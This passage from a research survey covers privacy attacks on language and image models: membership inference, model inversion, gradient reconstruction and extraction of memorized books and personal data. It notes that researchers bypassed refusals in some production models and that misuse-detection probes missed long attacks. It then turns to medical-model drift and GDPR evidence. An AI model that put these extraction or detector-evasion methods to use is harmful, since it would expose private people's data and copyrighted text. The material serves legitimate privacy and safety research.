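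Jun and No fine-tuned two such models, LLaDA and Dream, on 1,000 documents from each of six sources, for up to four passes. JUMP's mean AUC was 0.90 for LLaDA and 0.94 for Dream. On LLaDA, it found 47% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. The simple loss attack had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.59 on the same LLaDA models, so a test with that attack alone would have missed most of the leak.

JUMP's mean AUC on LLaDA rose from 0.53 after one training pass to 0.73 after two. The members and non-members were the same each time, so a difference between the two sets is unlikely to explain most of JUMP's success after two passes. A single pass isn't always safe, though. The pass that gave 0.53 consisted of only about 20 very small weight updates, and a single pass through all 6,000 documents gave an AUC of 0.75. In a separate test by Ilić and colleagues, their attack found 54% of the members of GPT-2-XL's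 fine-tuning data after one pass, at a 1% false-positive rate.

Without the original model, JUMP was much weaker. A version using only the fine-tuned model had mean AUCs of 0.61 for LLaDA and 0.64 for Dream. Substituting a related model for the original LLaDA gave AUCs of only 0.61 to 0.70, because the comparison then also picked up differences unrelated to the fine-tuning data.

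## Extraction and reconstruction of training data

Membership inference requires an attacker to already have the suspected record. Other attacks recover information the attacker lacks, but only some return an actual training record, while the rest produce a typical example or a well-informed guess.

### Model inversion

Fredrikson and colleagues introduced model inversion in 2014 with an attack on a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The attacker knew a patient's basic details and actual dose, but not the genetic variants that affect the dose. The attacker picked the most probable variant based on how common each one was and how closely the model's recommended dose for it matched the actual dose. In NIST's terms, this is attribute inference.

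A 2015 attack reconstructed faces from a face-recognition model trained on photos of 40 people. The attacker knows a person's name but has no photo of them. Starting from a plain image x, the attack repeatedly changes the pixels to increase f_y(x), the model's confidence that the image shows person y. The best crowd workers could use the resulting images to pick the right person from a line-up about 95% of the time.

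The recovered image shows a typical member of the class, not a training photo. It was recognisable because each class contained only one person. For a class such as "cat", the same attack would at best produce a generic cat. Removing any one cat photo from the training set would hardly change that image, so the image reveals almost nothing about that photo.

### Reconstruction from shared gradients

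In federated learning, users' devices send updates, such as gradients, to the server instead of raw data. Sometimes the server can calculate the data from a gradient. Suppose a network's first layer computes Wx + b from an input x. If the gradient for the bias b_i is g_i, the gradient for the weight W_ij is g_i · x_j, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives x_j. With a bias gradient of 0.2 and weight gradients of 0.1 and 0.16, the inputs were 0.5 and 0.8. If the device averages its gradient over several records, the division gives only a weighted combination of their inputs.

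Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, attacked networks where this shortcut isn't available. Their attacker starts with a random input x′ and label y′ and adjusts both to minimise

‖∇L(x′, y′) − ∇L(x, y)‖²,

where the second gradient is the one the device sent. When the two gradients match, x′ is usually close to the real record. Unlike model inversion, this attack can recover a specific small image almost pixel for pixel. But the attacker has to see an individual device's update, usually by running the server. Larger batches make the attack harder, and so does combining many users' updates before the server sees them. Someone who has only the finished model can't use it.

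### From planted secrets to GPT-2

Extraction works on a finished generative model. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Sharer*, tested for it by planting a sentence with a random number in the training text. They then ranked the planted number among all the numbers that could have taken its place, in order of the probability the model gave each one. They measured memorization by

exposure = log₂(number of possibilities) − log₂(rank).

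There are a billion nine-digit numbers, so a planted number that ranks first has an exposure of about 30. A number the model never saw would typically rank near the middle, which gives an exposure of about 1. "The Secret Sharer" also reports extracting three real credit card or Social Security numbers from a model trained on emails from the energy company Enron.

Two years later, Nicholas Carlini and eleven co-authors attacked GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on web pages. They generated many passages and used membership inference to select those most likely to come from the training data. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) reports that more than 600 of 1,800 candidates were verbatim training text. Some appeared in only one training document. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) quotes a definition that researchers use for such cases. A string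 is k-eidetic memorized if an attacker can extract it and it occurs in at most k training examples. A low k is usually more worrying, because text that appears on thousands of web pages is seldom secret.

Later work found three factors that make extraction more likely:

- **Duplication.** Models reproduce text that occurs many times in the training data far more often than text that occurs once. Rijo calls this the strongest of the three.
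- **Model size.** Larger models memorize more. A 2022 study by Carlini and colleagues estimated that GPT-J, with six billion weights, had memorized at least 1% of its training data.
- **Prompt length.** The more of a passage the attacker supplies, the more reliably the model continues it. In the same study, on a sample that deliberately included many repeated passages, GPT-J continued 33% correctly after 50 tokens and 65% after 450.

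Repetition isn't always necessary for memorization. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) compared memorized passages that occur more than five times in Pythia's training data with rarer ones. Training on other text tended to undo the learning of the frequent passages, which may explain why they needed repetition, but it interfered much less with the rare ones. The comparison used only 32 passages of each kind, so it suggests a mechanism but doesn't show how many memorized passages are rare.

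### Greedy and probabilistic extraction

The usual test, like Google's test of VaultGemma, prompts the model with 50 tokens from a training passage and checks whether its output exactly matches the next 50. It uses greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely next token and so gives one fixed answer. The test therefore takes little compute, but small differences can change its result. Eichin and colleagues couldn't reproduce 10–20% of the Pythia passages that an earlier project had listed as memorized, probably because of tiny numerical differences between computer systems.

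Chatbots usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Probabilistic extraction measures how often the right one would appear. It multiplies the probabilities of the correct tokens:

p = p(z₁ | prompt) · p(z₂ | prompt, z₁) · … · p(z₅₀ | prompt, z₁, …, z₄₉).

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, give an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact continuation of one passage. The greedy test detected no memorization because a slightly different version was more likely, at 14.8%. A third version, also nearly identical to the original, had a probability of 6.7%. Someone worried about copying would probably count all three, which gives a risk of at least 35.8%.

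A 50-token passage has more than a trillion near-identical versions, even if at most two tokens are changed. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues therefore search only the most probable continuations, which gives a guaranteed lower bound on the total risk. For OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia text, counting near-copies raised the share of extractable passages from 1.42% to 2.57%.

Chen and Shokri, in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, instead count the tokens in a continuation that greedy decoding gets wrong. They use a membership inference score at each step to steer the model towards tokens it trained on, and recover some ten-token continuations in which greedy decoding had made one or two mistakes. They describe about 90% of training sequences as partially memorized, which seems far too high because their definition includes any continuation with at least one mistake, even if the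 model had learned nothing specific about it.

### Extracting whole books

An average over random training text can hide extreme cases. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, therefore measured memorization separately for 200 books. It varied enormously between books and models. According to an abstract of the underlying study, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, the largest models hadn't memorized most books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few, including *1984*, almost entirely.

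These results didn't show whether users could extract books from commercial models, because companies add safeguards to those models. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four of them in *Extracting books from production language models* (January 2026). They gave each model a short opening from a book and measured how much of the rest it produced. Their measure joins matching passages separated by only a few words, discards any that remain shorter than 100 words, and divides the number of matched words by the length of the book. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

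| Model | Share of book reproduced | Longest near-verbatim passage | Researchers had to bypass refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | Yes |

Passages this long are overwhelming evidence of memorization. As a check, the researchers also tried to extract a novel published after the models' training had ended, and they failed at the first step with every model.

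The table can't be used to rank the models, because each figure comes from the most successful run and the settings differed between models. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% reflects that refusal as well as memorization. This book was also unusually easy to extract. Ahmed and colleagues tested thirteen books, mostly ones that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized, and most runs on the copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

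Newer models have superseded all four. A later study, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), reported that fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 could reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. These percentages aren't comparable with those in the table, because they count matches as short as five words and combine many attempts. In the largest set of tests, 77% of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words. In one of several much stronger results, passages of more than 50 words covered 69% of the children's novel *Coraline*. The three models in this study are also out of date, and there seems to be no published test of this kind on the models the same companies offered in late 2026.

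### Copying in ordinary use

*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) distinguishes extraction, where a user deliberately gets a model to copy training text, from regurgitation, where the model copies it regardless of the user's intent. Most research measures extraction. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) measures both in three models with public training data. At most 0.03% of outputs were exact copies of training text at least 50 tokens long when the prompts were ordinary sentences, compared with 0.14% to 0.52% when the prompts were the openings of training documents.

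In three of four comparisons, the models copied about as much training text, or more, when given no prompt or just one common word as when given the openings of training documents. Most of this text was software licences, code and templates. Counting copied tokens without checking what they contain could therefore make harmless boilerplate look like a serious leak.

Court filings give some evidence about copying in actual use. According to Rijo, OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for text from news organisations that are suing the company and found 24 cases of verbatim copying, or 0.00012%. This low rate is compatible with extensive memorization, because it depends on users' requests and the rest of the service as well as on the model. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that OpenAI added a filter against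 such copying at some point.

### Does copying prove memorization?

A model can reproduce a passage without having memorized it. A chatbot with web access may have just fetched the page, and some text is easy to predict, such as the end of a standard legal notice. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) criticise studies that count short or predictable matches as extraction. Two groups of researchers, led by Liu and by Morris, argued in 2025 that extraction is unreliable evidence because models can reproduce text that was not in their training data verbatim. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reply that some of this text probably had near-copies in the training data, and that researchers should ask whether a model reproduces training text more readily than comparable new text.

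One method of testing for memorization searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a given sentence. Researchers took its success with a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky as evidence that the model had memorized the line. But the method also succeeded with a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended. Its success therefore doesn't show that the model memorized Gretzky's line, though the model may well have done so.

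Failure to extract a passage is weak evidence that a model hasn't memorized it. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that a model may have memorized text that a particular method can't extract. In tests by Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, the original version of Llama 3.1 405B readily reproduced books, while the version trained to follow instructions hardly did. Further training brought most of the copying back, so the instruction training had mainly hidden what the model had memorized.

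### The matched-comparison test

In July 2026, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues proposed a test that makes the comparison with new text explicit:

1. Collect candidate passages that the model is known or suspected to have trained on, and similar control passages that it can't have seen.
2. Score every passage in the same way, for example by the probability of the correct continuation.
3. Choose a false-positive rate and use the controls to set the threshold. With 999 controls and a rate of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest control score.
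4. Claim memorization only for candidates that score above the threshold, and make no claim about the rest.

The 1% guarantee comes from a simple symmetry. If a candidate is really new text of the same kind as the controls, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 1,000 scores. Its chance of finishing in the top ten is therefore 10 in 1,000. The corresponding p-value for a candidate s, with N controls, is

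p(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1).

The researchers applied the test to OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after its training ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next ten exactly. It did for 377 of the training passages (7.54%) and for 91 of the new passages, which the model can't have memorized. The false-positive rate was (91 + 1)/5,001, or 1.84%. The researchers couldn't choose a stricter threshold to lower it, because greedy decoding gives only a yes or a no for each passage.

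Predictability alone would account for about 24% of the apparent extractions (1.84% divided by 7.54%), so that share isn't evidence of memorization. The calculation doesn't show which of the 377 passages make up that share.

With 50-token continuations, the model reproduced 0.74% of the training passages and one of the 5,000 new passages, which turned out to contain text from the training data. The longer test found fewer matches, but each was much stronger evidence of memorization. When the researchers used probabilities instead of greedy decoding and set the false-positive rate at about 0.1%, they found evidence of memorization in 2.64% of passages with 50 tokens and 1.06% with ten, after subtracting expected false positives.

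The guarantee depends on how well the controls match the candidates, and here the two groups came from different years. This is a milder version of the problem with WikiMIA. Text about older subjects may be easier for a model to predict because its training data covers them more, even if it hasn't memorized the passage. That could explain some of the ten-token matches, so the true share of false positives may be higher than 24%. Greater coverage is a much less plausible explanation for verbatim matches of 50 tokens.

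To measure how much of a single book a model had memorized, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used a later book by the same author as the control. They removed the control's quotations from older works and set the threshold for memorization at its highest remaining score. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, but essentially none of *Killer Instinct*. These results have no guaranteed false-positive rate because each threshold depends on one control book.

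Memorized text can also be practically impossible to extract. Some of the probability thresholds were as low as 10⁻²⁷. Even at a probability of 10⁻²¹, an attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the passage. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With a more realistic limit of 100,000 attempts, an attacker could expect to extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. The researchers therefore propose reserving the term "extractable memorization" for text that passes the matched comparison and an attacker could obtain with a realistic number of attempts.

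### Private people

Extraction results for famous books are a poor guide to the risk for private people. A popular novel may appear in the training data many times, in full and in quotations, while a person's phone number may appear only once. But leaking that one number can do more harm than copying a few words of the novel. Feldman's long-tail theory also gives a reason to expect models to memorize some rare records.

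Models have revealed real personal details besides the numbers in the Enron emails. The 2021 attack on GPT-2 recovered 32 passages with contact information, about half of it belonging to private individuals. In 2023, Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got ChatGPT to emit training data at 150 times its normal rate, and about 17% of the outputs they checked contained memorized personal information.

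In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) prompted Pythia models with the text that preceded each of 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in training documents. The model with 6.9 billion weights reproduced 13.6% of these details exactly, while the smallest model reproduced 2.7%. Memorization also increased with further training.

These rates don't directly measure what a stranger could learn. The attacker needs the text that precedes the detail, and anyone who has the document probably has the detail too. The risk is more realistic when someone has published a document with the personal details blacked out. Some answers may also be guesses, since a person's name and employer are often enough to work out their email address. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites researchers who argue that such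 clues in prompts inflate estimates of memorization. A matched comparison with addresses created after the model's training could show how many of the 66 were guessable.

Most private details are much shorter than the 50 tokens that researchers usually require as evidence of extraction, so standard tests can miss them. A short detail can still be strong evidence if it is random, because a model has only a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing a random nine-digit number. The 2019 experiments with planted secrets relied on this. Developers can still plant such numbers before training, but outsiders can't. There seem to be no published estimates of how often the production models of late 2026 reveal private people's details.

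## Distribution shift in systems in use

Outsiders rarely have the data to measure how distribution shift affects a commercial product. Hospitals are the main exception because they record what happens to patients after a model makes its prediction. Researchers have used these records to compare models' performance with their developers' figures and to track one model's performance over several years.

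### X-rays that reveal the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia and tested them on X-rays from the same sources they were trained on and from different ones. This was a simulation with real hospital data, since no doctor used the neural networks on patients.

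A network trained on X-rays from both the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two sources combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. Its AUC on X-rays from Indiana was 0.815, which is higher than on either source alone. The combined figure was therefore misleading, and the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 is not good evidence that the network got worse in Indiana.

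That figure was so high because pneumonia was much more common in the X-rays from Mount Sinai (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%). About nine in ten of the X-rays with pneumonia therefore came from Mount Sinai, and eight in ten of the others came from the NIH. Ranking the X-rays by source alone, with every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, gave an AUC of 0.861.

A separate network correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two places. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the source. Training a model for a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and emergency department had different scanners and different rates of pneumonia, and a network could tell their X-rays apart every time.

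To test whether the pneumonia detectors used such cues, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with pneumonia in 5% overall. When both sources had the same pneumonia rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from those sources and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new X-rays from those sources and fell to 0.641 on the Indiana X-rays. The Indiana figures are uncertain by about 0.09 either way because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia. The rise on the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays is much clearer evidence that the network used the hospital as a cue.

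Testing at another hospital doesn't catch every spurious feature. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a model could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. It might do well at every hospital and still miss the untreated patients who need the diagnosis.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software manages patient records at many US hospitals, released a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers reported an AUC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays.

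At the alert threshold the researchers chose, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Only 12% of those alerts were right, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a summary from the University of Michigan's health-policy institute (IHPI). Epic objected that the threshold was too low for ordinary ward staff and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company also pointed out that the model would probably have flagged 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The threshold affects the number of alerts but not the AUC, so it can't explain the gap between the AUC of 0.63 and Epic's own figures.

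Much of that gap may come from differences in how the two groups evaluated the model rather than from distribution shift. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded scores from after clinicians had intervened. A model whose inputs include an order for antibiotics can easily "predict" that a doctor suspects an infection. Karandeep Singh, of the Michigan team, said that Epic wasn't wrong in its analysis but had answered a different question.

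Differences between hospitals are better evidence of shift. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) includes figures for nine hospitals in one network, where the AUC of Epic's sepsis model ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. It was lowest at the two hospitals with the highest sepsis rates, about 12%. A higher rate can't lower the AUC by itself, because the AUC is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so the patients must have differed in other ways too. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

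Patel and colleagues estimated an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model across all the studies they found. Epic's models for readmission and end-of-life care also fell short of the company's figures, but its model for sudden deterioration scored 0.79, close to the 0.80 Epic reported. Epic replied that most of these studies tested first-generation models, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*.

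The second version of the sepsis model performs considerably better than the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had first fine-tuned the model on its own records.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Score at which the model catches 60% of sepsis | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
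|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The thresholds differ so much that a hospital can't safely copy another's. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The AUCs exclude patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because the model's scores are unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

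The old model scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients, so the new version's advantage isn't due to easier patients. Some of the advantage may come from local fine-tuning and some from the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues used the Sepsis-3 criteria, and according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the new version was trained to predict sepsis as defined by those same criteria. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version.

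### One risk score over several years

The US Department of Veterans Affairs scores more than five million veterans for their risk of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores from December of each year with the veterans' outcomes over the next 90 days. In the high-risk group, defined as the top 10% of scores, 18.3% were hospitalized or died in that period for 2016, but only 14.3% for 2020. The decline began with the pandemic, and there was no significant change from 2016 to 2018.

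Most of this change came from a drop in the outcome rate. The share of all veterans who were hospitalized or died fell from 3.76% in 2016 to 2.97% in 2020, while the score still flagged 10% of veterans and found about 48% of the true cases. At the 2016 detection rate and the 2020 outcome rate, 14.4% of the flags would have been correct, almost exactly the actual share. The model hardly got worse at ranking veterans by risk, but its probabilities became less accurate for those at the highest risk.

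The extra false alarms still matter to anyone who relies on the flags. The VA has used the high-risk group to track palliative care, which aims to relieve the symptoms of serious illness. Among high-risk veterans who had a palliative care visit, the share who neither died nor were hospitalized within 90 days rose from 61% in 2018 to 69% in 2020.

Some models' performance falls less in use. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality prediction model* reports only a modest fall in AUC for a model that predicts deaths after surgery. The original data included outpatients, while the new test covered only inpatients. Outpatients are mostly low-risk and easy to predict, so leaving them out could lower the AUC even if the model did as well as before on inpatients.

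### Prompts from other users

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) uses English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. It groups the prompts by date, region and type of user (how early they started using the service and how often they used it), which gives 192 combinations of training and test prompts.

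For each combination, they fine-tuned one model on prompts from a different source and another on prompts from the same source as the test. The training answers for both came from OpenAI's models. GPT-4o then compared the two models' answers to 100 test prompts. They repeated this with three small open models, for a total of 81 fine-tuned models. The table shows how the model trained on prompts from the different source performed. Similarity runs from 0 to 1, and two random samples of WildChat prompts had a similarity of 0.96.

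| What differed | Combinations | Lost | Won | Tied | Similarity of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 44% | 37% | 16% | 0.54 |
| Type of user | 56 | 87% | 2% | 9% | 0.61 |
| Region | 72 | 88% | 1% | 9% | 0.05 |

The mismatched model lost an average of 73% of head-to-head comparisons, as judged by another model. This loss rate doesn't measure how much quality fell, because a slightly worse answer can lose nearly every comparison.

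The effect of time looks mild partly because of the study design. A model tested on month five might have trained on months zero to two, while the model it was compared with trained on months zero to five, so the two shared much of their training data. The results for users and regions are surprisingly lopsided. Better training data for one group can't explain them, because each pair of groups was tested in both directions. Memorization might explain some of the gap. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users often submit the same template with small changes. They removed exact duplicates, but a model tested on the group it was trained on could still have seen near-copies of its test prompts during training.

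The study is most relevant to small models built for a particular group of customers. It didn't test whether a large general-purpose chatbot has the same problem.

### Misuse detectors and long prompts

AI companies use automatic detectors to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. One kind, called a probe, is a small classifier that needs little compute and reads a language model's internal signals as the model processes a prompt. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on short and very long ones. The table gives results for five probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that the researchers asked to judge the same prompts.

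| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighting of tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Learned weighting, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Learned weighting, highest-scoring tokens only | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Learned weighting, highest-scoring run of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
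| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The simplest probe failed on long prompts because it averages the scores of all tokens, and harmless tokens can outweigh harmful ones. Suppose each of the 50 tokens in a harmful request scores 4 and every harmless token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 1.5. With 900,000 harmless tokens around the request, it is almost exactly −1. Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this problem, but gives a long harmless prompt far more chances to produce a high score by accident. Averaging over short runs of tokens is a good compromise.

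Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues say their findings have informed the detectors Google now uses with Gemini. They made the long prompts by combining requests with large amounts of code, so error rates on real long prompts may differ.

### Watching for shift without labels

The most reliable way to detect a shift is to compare predictions with outcomes. But the VA has to wait 90 days for each outcome, and nobody checks most chatbot prompts. Operators therefore also monitor the model's inputs and outputs. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* warns that this indirect monitoring can miss changes that matter to patients, and that many health systems lack the infrastructure and expertise to monitor routinely.

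A simple input alarm divides the change in a feature's average since training by the feature's standard deviation. Kolla and colleagues counted anything above 0.1 as a notable shift. If patients' average pulse rises from 75 to 77 and the standard deviation is 12, the result is 0.17 and the alarm goes off, even if the model barely uses the pulse. Operators can also train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, as in importance weighting.

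The X-ray study shows how such an alarm could go off when performance has barely dropped. A classifier recognised about 96% of Indiana's X-rays as Indiana's, so an alarm monitoring the inputs would have gone off there. But the network trained only on NIH X-rays had an AUC of 0.725 in Indiana and 0.750 on the NIH's own X-rays, a difference that was not statistically significant. With so few pneumonia cases, the test could have missed a moderate decline.

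Input alarms can also miss a model's failures. If a hospital adopts a broader definition of sepsis, the correct answers change but the patients' measurements don't. In the chatbot study, prompts from different types of user were more alike than prompts from different months, but the mismatched models lost about twice as often.

Monitoring the model's outputs wouldn't have helped the VA much. The average predicted risk was 3.7% in both 2016 and 2020, although the true rate had fallen by a fifth. The number of flags couldn't change either, because the VA's threshold always selects the top 10%. Even where the number of alerts can change, a rise is ambiguous. For example, Kolla and colleagues mention a sepsis model that produced more alerts early in the pandemic, when hospitals also had sicker patients.

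Even when outcomes are known, a problem can go unnoticed if performance is judged by the wrong measure. The VA score's overall accuracy was 89.9% in both years, and its AUC was also stable. The change appeared only in measures based on the flagged veterans or on the predicted probabilities.

Checking the outcomes of a random sample is better than predicting accuracy from unlabelled data, which has generally failed on natural shifts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 18.3% to 14.3%, an operator would need to check about 1,300 flagged patients from each period. That is feasible for a large health system but hard for a small hospital.

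When monitoring finds a problem, Kolla and colleagues recommend recalibrating the model's probabilities after small shifts and retraining the model after large, lasting ones. Recalibration usually keeps patients in the same order, so it wouldn't change which veterans are in the VA's top 10%.

### Finding the cause

Hospital records can show that a model did worse in one place or year than in another, but they seldom show why, because many things change together. During the pandemic, veterans made fewer office visits and used more telehealth, and their rate of hospital stays and deaths fell. Kolla and colleagues refitted the VA model without the inputs that had shifted, and its performance declined just as much. An alarm that monitored the inputs would have gone off at the right time, but the shifts it flagged did not cause the decline.

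Using a model can also change the outcomes it predicts. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, discuss cases where clinicians respond to a warning by preventing the event. If a model correctly flags 100 patients and treatment protects 40 of them, those 40 will be recorded as false alarms, and the model will look less accurate because care was better. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* raises the same concern about intensive care. A model retrained on such records could learn that these patients were at low risk.

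The bias can also make a model look better. Under the criteria Wong and colleagues used, a patient counts as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert may prompt them to do both, and the patient then counts as a correct prediction. Sepsis rates at the four health systems didn't change after the new model was introduced, which suggests the effect was small.

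Comparisons that change one thing at a time give better evidence of causes. Zech and colleagues did this by varying the pneumonia rates in their training sets, and Wong and colleagues did it by running the old sepsis model silently alongside the new one. Running both models silently would also have removed the effect of alerts on treatment, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

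## What courts and regulators accept as evidence

The same attack can be strong evidence in a data protection case and weak evidence in a copyright case, or the reverse, because the burden of proof differs. In data protection, the developer has to show that a model doesn't reveal personal data from its training set, whereas in copyright the owner of a work has to show that the model contains that work.

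### When a model counts as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people but not anonymous information. In 2024, Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national authorities, whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The EDPB concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* that such models are not always anonymous and that authorities must judge each one separately.

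Some models can't be anonymous because their purpose is to supply personal data, such as a model fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice. For other models, the likelihood of two events must be "insignificant" for every person in the training data:

- someone extracts that person's data directly from the model
- someone obtains the data through queries, whether or not they meant to.

Authorities must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. A model that anyone can download may therefore need to withstand more attacks than one that only employees can use. Output filters help only against attacks made through queries, because anyone with the weights can bypass them.

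The EDPB suggests that authorities look at how the developer selected the data, whether training used regularisation or differential privacy, and how the model held up against attacks such as membership inference, model inversion, reconstruction and the reproduction of training data. It warns that passing such tests shows resistance only to the attacks tested. The HAMP defence, for example, withstood earlier attacks but not one that used only labels.

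Requiring a low risk for every person is much stricter than requiring a low average risk. Suppose a developer picks 1,000 people at random from a million in the training data, and an attack extracts nothing about them. At 95% confidence, the same attack could still work on up to 0.3% of the million, or about 3,000 people. A differential privacy proof covers every record and every attack, but the opinion doesn't say which ε is small enough. At an ε of 1, an attack with a 1% false-positive rate could identify up to 2.7% of members, and authorities could reasonably disagree about whether that is insignificant.

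If a developer's documentation doesn't convince a data protection authority that a model is anonymous, the authority can find that the developer breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, without extracting anyone's data from the model. If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its later use, even if the training was unlawful, as long as that use involves no other personal data.

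Data protection authorities now emphasise attack-based tests in their guidance, as Even and colleagues note. In guidance issued in 2025, France's authority, the CNIL, asks developers to analyse and document whether the GDPR applies to their models, using attack tests as part of the evidence. It has also started a project with French researchers to build software for these tests.

### Two rulings on copies inside models

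In November 2025, courts in Munich and London ruled a week apart on whether a model contains copies of its training data. The Munich court found that it does and the London court disagreed, but they had very different evidence.

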